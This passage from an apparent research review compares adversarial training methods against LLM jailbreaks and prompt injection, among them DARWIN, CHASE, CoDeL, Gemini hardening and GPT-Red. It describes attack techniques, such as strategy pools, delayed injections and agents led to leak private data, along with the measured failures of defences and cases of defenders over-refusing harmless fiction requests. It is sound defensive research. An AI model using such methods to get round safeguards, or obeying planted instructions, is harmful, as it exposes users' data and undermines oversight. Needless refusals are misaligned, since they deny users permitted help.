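An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 60 attempts would give her about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The evasion rate per message can therefore be much lower than the success rate per request for the same guardrail.

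### Learning from one example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes that defenders should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and focus on quickly blocking similar ones. When a new jailbreak appears, a language model writes many variants of it, and the defender retrains a guardrail on them.

After seeing one example of each attack strategy, their best method cut the success rate of attacks similar to the examples by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, at most about 0.2% of the similar attacks and 3.3% of the less similar ones would still succeed. Like the reactive defender of Barth and colleagues, the method accepts that the first use of a strategy may work.

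### Anthropic's classifiers and human attackers

Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, start from rules instead of observed attacks. A "constitution" lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use it to write many harmful and harmless examples, and rewrite some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples screens users' messages, and another screens the chatbot's replies.

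By Anthropic's estimate, people then spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. Nobody found one. This tested the system against new, motivated human attackers, but the early version they attacked refused far too many harmless requests.

An improved version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack its system in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

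The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each reply along with the preceding conversation, because checking replies in isolation had left the earlier system vulnerable. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected chatbot would. At least part of the improvement came from giving the classifier more of the conversation rather than from adding attacks to its training data.

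### DARWIN's pool of strategies

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much closer to the archive loop. Its archive contains general strategies for disguising a request, written as reusable templates, so it stores attackers instead of messages. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining or altering existing strategies, and from revising those that failed. A strategy enters the pool only if it gets past a small chatbot at least 80% of the time and isn't too similar to one already there.

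An attack applies one strategy to a request. If that fails, it can add a second and then a third to the same message, with up to 60 attempts per request in the tests. The program keeps a table, T, of how promising each strategy is as a follow-up to each of the others. After it has tried strategy j following strategy i, the new entry is

T(i, j) + 0.1 × [r + 0.5 × (largest entry in row j) − T(i, j)]

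where r is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The program then rescales row i so that its entries add up to 1, and uses them as the chances of picking each strategy next. With 200 strategies, every entry starts at 0.5%. A single success raises an entry to about 9.5%, while a failure barely lowers it, so the attacker soon favours combinations that have worked on this particular target.

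The guard starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail with 8 billion parameters, and trains for 20 rounds of 500 messages each. In each round, 50 messages are harmful and 450 are harmless. Half of each group is disguised, so the guard can't do well by treating disguise as a sign of harm.

The finished guard wrongly blocked 20% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless messages out of training, it blocked 41%, and when they left out all harmless messages, it blocked 75%. Both of these versions also caught more harmful messages, so they would look better than the finished guard if judged only by evasion rates.

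On nine public sets of harmful messages, the finished guard had an average evasion rate of 5.0%, compared with 15.3% for Qwen3Guard and 11.0% for the best other guardrail in the comparison. It blocked almost none of the ordinary questions in six further sets. Qi and colleagues also trained guards on the same number of examples but with different kinds of attack:

| Attacks used in training | Average evasion rate |
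|---|---|
| Fixed messages from the 200-strategy attacker | 10.4% |
| 100-strategy attacker, rerun on the current guard | 9.7% |
| 200-strategy attacker, rerun on the current guard | 7.5% |
| Growing pool that ignores how the guard responds | 8.3% |
| Growing pool that adapts to the guard (DARWIN) | 5.0% |

The 200-strategy attacker was more useful when the trainer reran it on the current guard than when its messages stayed fixed. This supports storing attackers instead of the messages they produced. The benefit of a growing pool is less clear from this table. Without feedback from the guard, the growing pool did slightly worse than a fixed pool of 200, perhaps because it had fewer strategies for most of training.

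### Attack families that DARWIN had never used

The nine public sets are a weak test of protection against new methods. DARWIN collected many of its strategies from public sources, so the sets may contain other examples of the same strategies.

For a cleaner test, Qi and colleagues excluded whole families of attacks from both the attacker's development and the guard's training. They grouped the attacks by how they work rather than by their wording. They then applied 30 strategies from the excluded families to 100 harmful requests, which were also held out, and gave every guard the same messages.

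The guard saved when the pool had 50 strategies let through 54% of these messages, and the final guard let through 26%. Continued training on the original 50 strategies lowered the rate only to 49%, while training on a pool that grew without using the guard's responses lowered it to 38%. The new strategies therefore seem to have lowered the rate by 11 percentage points, and the feedback from the guard by another 12. The comparison doesn't include the guards' false positive rates, so some of the improvement could come from guards blocking more messages in general, including harmless ones.

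Nobody had adapted these messages to the guard, and adapted attacks can succeed far more often. Qwen3Guard missed 1.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set, in their original form. With up to 60 attempts per request, DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past it, and needed fewer than three attempts on average. DARWIN's own guards were also vulnerable to later attackers. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard saved when the attacker had 50.

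Qi and colleagues also used DARWIN's attacker against four chatbots from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had trained attackers and defenders together. It succeeded on between 92% and 100% of requests. This is a good test of how the chatbots handle a new attacker, because DARWIN's attacker wasn't involved in training them. Qi and colleagues didn't run an equally independent attacker against DARWIN's own guard.

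### CHASE: three rounds of attack and defence

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the chatbot itself to refuse jailbreaks, with no separate guardrail. The defender is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The attacker is another language model that rewrites harmful requests. It gets no examples of jailbreaks and learns what works through reinforcement learning.

The attacker's reward is

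(how specific and convincing the harmful answer is) × (how well the answer fulfils the original request)

and it is zero if the chatbot refuses. Multiplying the two scores keeps the attacker from changing the subject. A detailed answer to a different question might score 0.9 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.09, while a middling answer to the right question might score 0.6 twice, for a reward of 0.36. If the reward were the average of the two, the gap would be only 0.5 against 0.6.

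Training the defender was harder. The method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones, but the original chatbot complied with the attacker's successful rewrites, so there were few refusals to reinforce. After this stage, the chatbot refused only 48% of those rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues then collected its best refusals, had another language model write refusals where there were none, and trained the chatbot directly on these refusals and on helpful answers to harmless questions.

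They tested the chatbot with five existing attack methods that neither side had trained on. PAIR and TAP repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the chatbot's replies, AutoDAN searches by mutating prompts, PAP uses persuasion, and the fifth translates the request into a language that chatbots handle less well. The score is 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The table gives the average over two sets of 100 requests.

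| Attack in the test | Original chatbot | Trained on PAIR attacks | CHASE, round 1 | CHASE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The chatbot trained on an archive of PAIR attacks became good at resisting PAIR but few other attacks. The same training procedure gave much broader protection when it used CHASE's attacks, so the difference must come from the training attacks.

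The five methods weren't used in training, but some of the test requests may have been. Half of the requests come from a collection called JailbreakBench, which one appendix of the paper lists among the attacker's training data, though another appendix mentions only the other collection, BeaverTails. Overlap can't explain the whole improvement, because scores also fell a lot on the BeaverTails requests, which came from a separate test portion.

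Results for PAIR also depend heavily on whether the tester reruns the attack. After the first round, stored PAIR messages from JailbreakBench never succeeded against the chatbot. When Markasserithodi and colleagues ran PAIR afresh against it on JailbreakBench requests, the chatbot refused only 11% of the time. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

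The protection came with many false refusals. After the first round, CHASE's chatbot refused none of 100 ordinary requests but 55.6% of 250 harmless XSTest requests written to sound harmful, including 92% of those set in games or fiction. Its general quality score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report these figures for later rounds. DARWIN's guard, by comparison, blocked 2.4% of the harmless XSTest requests.

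### More answers, but worse ones

In each round, the attacker continued training against the latest chatbot. The share of its attempts that the chatbot answered rather than refused rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the average score of its attempts fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

Both can happen because an attempt counts as successful whenever the chatbot doesn't refuse, even if the answer is useless. The average value of an answer to the attacker, calculated by dividing the score by the share of attempts that got an answer, was 0.92 in the first round, 0.39 in the second and 0.29 in the third. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the chatbot while keeping the harmful request intact. The chatbot's training may also have contributed, because it gave extra reward for redirecting users to safe information, and the judge may not have counted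 all such replies as refusals.

These scores are also the closest thing in CHASE to a fresh-attacker test, because the attacker had trained against the chatbot it was meant to beat. Its score fell by 9% from the second round to the third. Over the corresponding round of defence, the average score of the five existing methods fell by 40%, from 0.272 to 0.162. On JailbreakBench requests, the trained attacker's score barely changed, from 0.311 to 0.306. The attacker had an extra round of training by then, so the chatbot may have improved more than this suggests. But judging by the five existing methods alone would have overestimated how much harder the chatbot had become to attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues did not train an attacker against the third-round chatbot.

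### Attackers that converge on one style

CHASE's attacker came to rely on fictional settings. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had noticed a similar problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, when they trained attackers and defenders together with GRPO. The attacks became less and less varied, which they warn may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. They tried two recent techniques for keeping the attacks varied, but neither solved the problem.

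Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learns from the results. It does this twice per round, and then the defender, a small chatbot called Phi-4-mini, trains on up to 64 of the successful attacks. A language model turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Then

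diversity retained = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks / average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks

where the distances are always between attacks for the same request. After 12 rounds, the three attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their original diversity. Over the same period, the success rate of their first attempt against the untrained defender rose from between 0% and 4% to between 58% and 81%.

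In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell. Part of the later fall comes from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Adjusting for length raises the final figures to about 0.7.

A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It repeated the training in three versions: one unchanged, one with a defender that never trained, and one with the attacker's learning rate halved.

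| | Both sides train | Defender never trains | Attacker learns at half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity retained after 24 attacker updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Success against the current defender, last four updates | 57–65% | 51–67% | 25–35% |
| Attacks sharing the most common opening, last four updates | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

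The attacks became less varied even when the defender stayed the same, so the defender learning to block other methods can't be the only cause. Tava thinks the most likely cause is the attacker's reward, which depends only on whether an attack succeeds. If 4 of the 16 attacks on a request succeed, GRPO gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same weight whether it is the first of its kind or the hundredth. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so the attacker could earn more reward by producing more like them.

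The attacks narrowed mainly in style. By the end, most began with the same four words, whatever the request, although the rest of the wording overlapped no more than before. In one earlier run, the attacks within each family grew more alike while the mix of families became more even, so counting families would not have revealed the narrowing.

### Perfect accuracy on the training pairs

The defender learned from pairs of replies to the same successful attack. Each pair contained a short refusal, which it should prefer, and the harmful answer it had given. From the eighth round to the last, its accuracy on the final 20 pairs of each update was 100%. But the attacker's success rate didn't fall. In the last four updates it was between 57% and 65%, about the same as against the defender that never trained.

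An accuracy of 100% on this measure doesn't even show that archive evasion was low, because a pair counts as correct if the trained defender favours the refusal more strongly than the original defender did. If the original would refuse a certain attack 1% of the time and the trained one 10% of the time, the pair could count as correct even though the attack still works nine times out of ten.

However, the last attacker from the run in which both sides trained succeeded in 84% of its attacks on the untrained defender, well above its success rate against the trained one. The comparison is rough because the two rates are for different requests, but it suggests that both sides had improved and that the attacker had kept up with the defender.

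The main limit of the result, as Tava points out, is that each defender update took only about 12 small steps on at most 96 pairs. Longer training might have changed the outcome. Tseng and colleagues, by comparison, trained each Go defender until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped rising. Each version also ran only once. The first two runs in the table had already diverged by the end of the first two attacker updates, even though their settings were identical until then, so chance could partly explain why narrowing seemed to come later when the defender trained.

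### What a narrow attacker leaves out of the archive

An archive filled by such an attacker is a record of its habits. Late in the run in which both sides trained, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. The others still worked on half of the attempts, but the attacker had almost stopped producing them. If 85% of its attacks have the common opening, then so do about 87% of the successes that could go into an archive:

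0.85 × 62% / (0.85 × 62% + 0.15 × 52%) = 87%

Rarer methods may not enter the archive at all. In the last three updates of Tava's first study, about 0.1% of the successful attacks disguised the request by encoding or misspelling it. If the trainer drew 64 of the successes at random, the chance of including at least one of these would be about 6%. A defender could block every attack in that archive without having learned anything about such disguises. Collecting more attacks from the same attacker would help only slowly, as with the Go attackers that kept producing versions of the cyclic attack.

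A narrow archive may also cause false refusals. If most of the attacks in training involve fiction, the easiest rule for a defender to learn is to refuse fiction. In Tava's first study, the share of successful attacks framed as fiction, a thought experiment or something similar rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. CHASE's attacker also converged on fictional settings, and the chatbot trained on its attacks refused nearly every harmless request about games and stories.

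The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that keep the best attack of each kind instead of the best attacks overall, as MAP-Elites did for Core War programs. DARWIN does something similar by rejecting strategies that are too close to existing ones. But its pool is also a selective sample, because every strategy must first succeed against one particular small chatbot at least 80% of the time. This excludes strategies that work only on other chatbots or that succeed half the time on all of them.

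## Agents that read untrusted text: defences against prompt injection

An attacker who uses prompt injection plants instructions in a web page, email or file and waits for someone else's AI agent to read them. Unlike a jailbreaker, she may never talk to the model directly. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, send email or edit files. If the agent mistakes the planted text for a genuine instruction, it may forward the user's private mail to the attacker when the user only asked for a summary.

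The attack is possible because the user's request and the retrieved text reach the model as one stream of words. Current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions from data, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They call this attack indirect, whereas in a direct prompt injection the attacker types the instructions into the conversation.

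Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It corresponds to a spam filter's evasion rate. The equivalent of a false positive is a legitimate task that the agent abandons because it mistakes harmless text for an attack.

### CoDeL: a searching attacker and a learning defender

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) began *CODEL* by rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and office chat. They kept each attack's goal and the place where the agent would read it, but changed the wording to blend into the user's task, so that the agent took several normal steps before doing any harm.

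This weakened three existing defences. Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model itself, had let through 3 of the 48 original attacks and now let through 10. The number rose from 7 to 16 for PIGuard and from 4 to 26 for TSGuard, both of which are separate guardrails.

CoDeL therefore trains the defender against an attacker that looks for delayed attacks. For each task, the attacker searches a tree whose branches represent when to inject, which general method to use, and what to write. A language model proposes the methods and the text. The score of a branch is

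(share of its attacks that succeeded) × (average delay of the successful ones) + (a bonus for rarely tried branches)

The delay is the number of turns between the agent reading the text and first departing from its task, divided by the length of the run. Suppose one method succeeds in eight of ten attempts with an average delay of 0.1, and another in three of ten with a delay of 0.5. Multiplying success rate by delay gives the first a score of 0.08 and the second 0.15, so the search ranks the second higher. An attack that always works immediately scores only the bonus, so the search may miss fast attacks.

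The defender is a small open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for safety and for progress on the user's task. A step that rejects the attack earns 2 points, and one that carries it out loses 8. A step that advances the user's task earns 1.2, and one that wastes time loses 2.5. Rejecting the attack but giving up on the task therefore scores −0.5, while rejecting it and continuing the task scores 3.2.

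CoDeL's long-term memory belongs to the attacker, whose search trees and record of what has worked carry over from round to round. The defender trains by reinforcement learning on newly found attacks, with harmless examples making up about a quarter of the mix. This training doesn't have to include old attacks, although a penalty discourages large changes to the defender in any one round. *CoER* (2026), a similar defence, lists "historical-population serving" among its training settings, which suggests that it does train against past opponents.

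### Freezing one side at a time

Yang and colleagues ran the training with both sides learning, then with only the defender learning, and then with only the attacker learning.

| Who learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only, against AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

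The last row helps to interpret the first. When both sides learn, attack success can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker searches badly. In the last row, the same kind of search more than doubled its success against a fixed defender, so the attacker could clearly improve. In a further run without the reward for delay, attack success levelled off at about 51%.

Attack success fell fastest against the fixed attacks, but the defender may also have learned least from them, for two reasons. First, a defender can stop a fixed list of attacks by learning features they happen to share, such as a blunt command in the middle of an email. Second, the defender runs out of mistakes to learn from. Like GRPO, the training method compares several responses to the same prompt, here eight. If all eight get the same safety score, the defender learns nothing about safety from that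 prompt.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of eight responses to a prompt independently resists or obeys the attack. If the chance of obeying is 40%, all eight resist only 2% of the time, so nearly every prompt provides a useful comparison. If the chance is 4.5%, all eight resist 69% of the time. An attacker that keeps searching replaces prompts that now rarely work with new ones that still do.

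### The same defenders on other attacks

Yang and colleagues tested the trained defenders on AgentDojo tasks kept out of training. They also tested CoDeL on AutoDojo and ASPI, two outside programs that, by their description, adapt the injections to the defence under test. They included Meta-SecAlign for comparison.

| Test | Trained on fixed attacks | CoDeL | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AgentDojo tasks | 9.7% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
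| AutoDojo | not tested | 8.1% | 18.9% |
| ASPI | not tested | 12.4% | 17.5% |

In training, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the defender trained on fixed attacks and 3.2% of the time against CoDeL. On new tasks, CoDeL was the better defender, even though these tasks came from the same collection as the fixed attacks. CoDeL also completed more of the users' tasks, both with and without an attack.

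But the difference is small in absolute terms. Many of the published rates are multiples of 1/118, which suggests that the AgentDojo test has about 118 attacks. If so, CoDeL's advantage over the defender trained on fixed attacks is six or seven attacks. Yang and colleagues say CoDeL generalises because of continued pressure from the attacker, but they didn't run AutoDojo or ASPI on the other defender, which might have done better or worse than CoDeL there.

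They also tested CoDeL on 132 delayed attacks collected during the run in which only the attacker learned. It did better than the three defences from the first experiment, but this was an easier test because the attacks came from CoDeL's own search method and had been found against a different defender.

CoDeL didn't have the lowest attack success rate in every test. With Llama 3.1 as the base model, its rate on AgentDojo was 5.1%, and three other defences had lower rates but made the agent less useful. TSGuard, for instance, let through 3.4% of attacks, but the agent completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 80% for CoDeL.

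### Twelve published defences against adapted attackers

Many defences that did well in their original evaluations have failed against stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting an attack to each. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

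| Kind of defence | Names | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80%, 95% |

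(For Data Sentinel, the figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, which was about as well as without any defence.)

The attacks were not especially new. In one, a language model suggests changes to the most promising attempts, and the program keeps the best results. In another, the model that writes the attacks also learns from its successes. More than 500 people took part in a separate contest. On selected tests that both the automated search and the contestants had attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded on each test.

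Meta-SecAlign is the most informative case for archive training. AgentDojo's stored attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the adapted search reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones. They make an exception for training that keeps recomputing attacks against the current model, but only for the kinds of attack it computes.

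CoDeL comes close to this exception, and none of the 12 defences trained against an evolving attacker in quite the same way. But the failure of one of them, Data Sentinel, is a reason for caution. Data Sentinel trained its detector specifically to withstand attackers that adapt, yet the new attack got round it by redefining the task, which the training evidently hadn't covered.

The Meta-SecAlign result also suggests that CoDeL's own tests may have been too easy. AutoDojo succeeded only 18.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues retrained Meta-SecAlign on their own small model. Still, a stronger attacker might succeed far more than 8.1% of the time against CoDeL. Yang and colleagues don't report the simplest check, which would be to freeze the finished defender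 and restart CoDeL's own search against it, as in the run where only the attacker learned.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has plenty of computing power and, in the strongest tests, knows how the defence works. They say they aren't measuring how hard each defence is to break. Their results therefore show that a determined attacker can get through, but not whether a given defence would take an hour or a month to break.

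### How long a defence lasts

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) measured how long defences withstand repeated attacks. One model held three secrets, and a second model tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, the attacker built on whatever had come closest to working. The attacks were direct injections typed into the conversation, and the tests covered none of the defences that retrain the model.

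In the first 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, no defended model suffered a critical leak, which means a score of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five single defences that relied on a model's judgement would have passed a test of that length, but all five later had a critical leak, the weakest in round 39 (after 390 attempts) and the strongest in round 277 (after 2,770). In each case, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly broke through.

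Only an output filter prevented every leak across 15,000 attempts, whether used alone or with the other defences. The filter is a short program that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues conclude that security limits belong in ordinary program code. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems.

The count of zero leaks may be too low, because the filter and the scoring program both check only for word-for-word copies of the secrets. A disguised version of a secret could pass the filter without being counted as a leak. This kind of filter also requires someone to specify in advance what to block, and a harmful email or payment sent by an agent may look exactly like a legitimate one.

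The combination of all the defences except the output filter worked better than the paper's summary suggests. Of 5,000 attempts, 23 leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. A single secret is worth 0.30, so the attacker never obtained one in recognisable form. Each single defence had broken long before that many attempts.

### Google: training Gemini on attacks

Shi and colleagues at Google have described how they trained a deployed model against prompt injection. They simulated an attacker who wants an agent to reveal a private detail, such as a passport number, from a user's earlier conversation. The attacker doesn't know the number or what was said in the conversation, so the same planted text has to work on many users. Finding such a text for Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10 in queries.

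The team used three automated attack methods to find prompt injections that worked, and a fourth to turn them into thousands of varied examples. For each successful injection, they produced a safe response that ignored the planted instructions and continued with the user's request. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks that misuse an email tool but none that misuse a calendar tool.

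First came a test with 1,799 stored prompts, which involved five tools left out of training. The attacks had been designed for Gemini 2.0 and succeeded against it 92% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 they succeeded 18% of the time. Then the team ran the three attack methods afresh on the new model:

| Attack method | Email tool, used in training: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, left out: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
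|---|---|---|
| TAP, which branches out from promising wordings | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, which revises a text after criticism | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the gibberish attacks, even on the calendar tool. It helped far less against attacks in ordinary language, and the best of them still worked almost every time on the left-out tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at 18%.

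Google publishes results on attacks unseen in training, and some are poor. The tool was new to the model and the attacks were newly computed, but they came from the same methods that had produced the training examples, so attacks from a new method might have succeeded even more often.

But adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger. In 8 of 24 earlier comparisons on Gemini 2.0, attacks designed against the undefended model did better than attacks adapted to the defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave misleading feedback to the search for adapted attacks without removing the weakness, so careful testing includes both kinds of attack.

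A warning not to reveal private information, inserted after the retrieved text, protected the calendar tool much better than training did. It cut the success rate of the best attack method to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, training and the warning together cut it to 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes do want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Google uses this result to argue for several layers of defence.

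### OpenAI: a trained attacker for its own agents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes something close to the archive loop, which the company uses to protect a web-browsing agent that people use every day. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. This attacker can test each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. When it finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and releases the updated version. The announcement gives no success rates for attacks, whether or not they were used in training.

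*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) gives much more detail. It describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The researchers trained the attacker against many defenders at once, because attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of methods, as the jailbreak attackers had.

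In smaller experiments, they also found that defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker model. This agrees with CoDeL's result, although the fixed attackers here could still write new attacks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and published several tests with unseen attacks:

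- GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks, and the stronger half served as a test. Other tests used whole datasets left out of training, and one left out all agentic coding. The model's average success in resisting attacks was above 50% in each case, and 89% in the best. Grading errors kept some of these scores below 100%.
- In a replica of an earlier contest, with tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, GPT-Red's attempts succeeded less than 4% of the time.
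- GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original contest, once the team had corrected one grading error.

The 4% is an average per attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of success, as with jailbreaks. The human-written attacks were also old and aimed at other models.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account for the public, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This measures the model's resistance to the attacker whose attacks it trained on. In some of these tests GPT-Red could refine its attacks against GPT-5.6, but it was no longer being trained. Neither publication reports training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6.

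According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model from GPT-5.2 onwards. Each generation became harder for the attackers of its time to attack. GPT-Red itself, a stronger attacker, then trained against finished models up to GPT-5.5 and still found working attacks on all of them. Wallace and colleagues expect this to continue, since they plan to use more robust models to train better attackers.

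### The case for retraining anyway

Supporters of continual retraining don't claim that any round will be the last. OpenAI says in its announcement about the browser agent that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams aimed at people. It argues that finding and countering attacks faster makes them take more resources and leaves attackers less time to use them. Google likewise expects that, with training and other defences combined, successful attacks will take more resources and be easier to detect.

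The argument about response time is persuasive. In an invented example, attackers find a new method every 60 days, and the company takes 30 days to notice it and retrain. Attackers then have a working method half the time. If the company responds in three days instead, they have one only 5% of the time, even though they find new methods just as often. If the company finds a method before attackers do, it can reduce its exposure to that method to zero.

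This assumes that retraining blocks the whole method, but the 48 rewritten AgentDojo attacks show that a change of wording can make a blocked method work again. It also assumes that the company notices the attack. An attacker who saves a method for a few valuable targets may be able to keep using it for a long time. The defender also has to survive the first use, as with the reactive defender of Barth and colleagues. If an agent can empty a bank account, a single attack may do too much damage for later retraining to help. This is one reason OpenAI advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check what the agent is about to do before confirming it.

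There is less evidence that attacks come to take more effort. Shi and colleagues report how many queries each method needed to find its best text. On the calendar tool, TAP needed 4,320 queries against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5, for nearly the same success rate. On the email tool, Actor-Critic needed almost three times as many queries against the newer model and did worse. These samples are small, but they don't show a consistent rise. In Go, too, the extra defence hadn't clearly made the next attack take more effort.

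GPT-Red was certainly expensive to train, and few criminals could afford to break GPT-5.6 if that required an attacker on the same scale. But the people in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they were tested on without training any model. The cost argument depends on the price of the cheapest new attack that works on each successive model, which OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-Red don't estimate.
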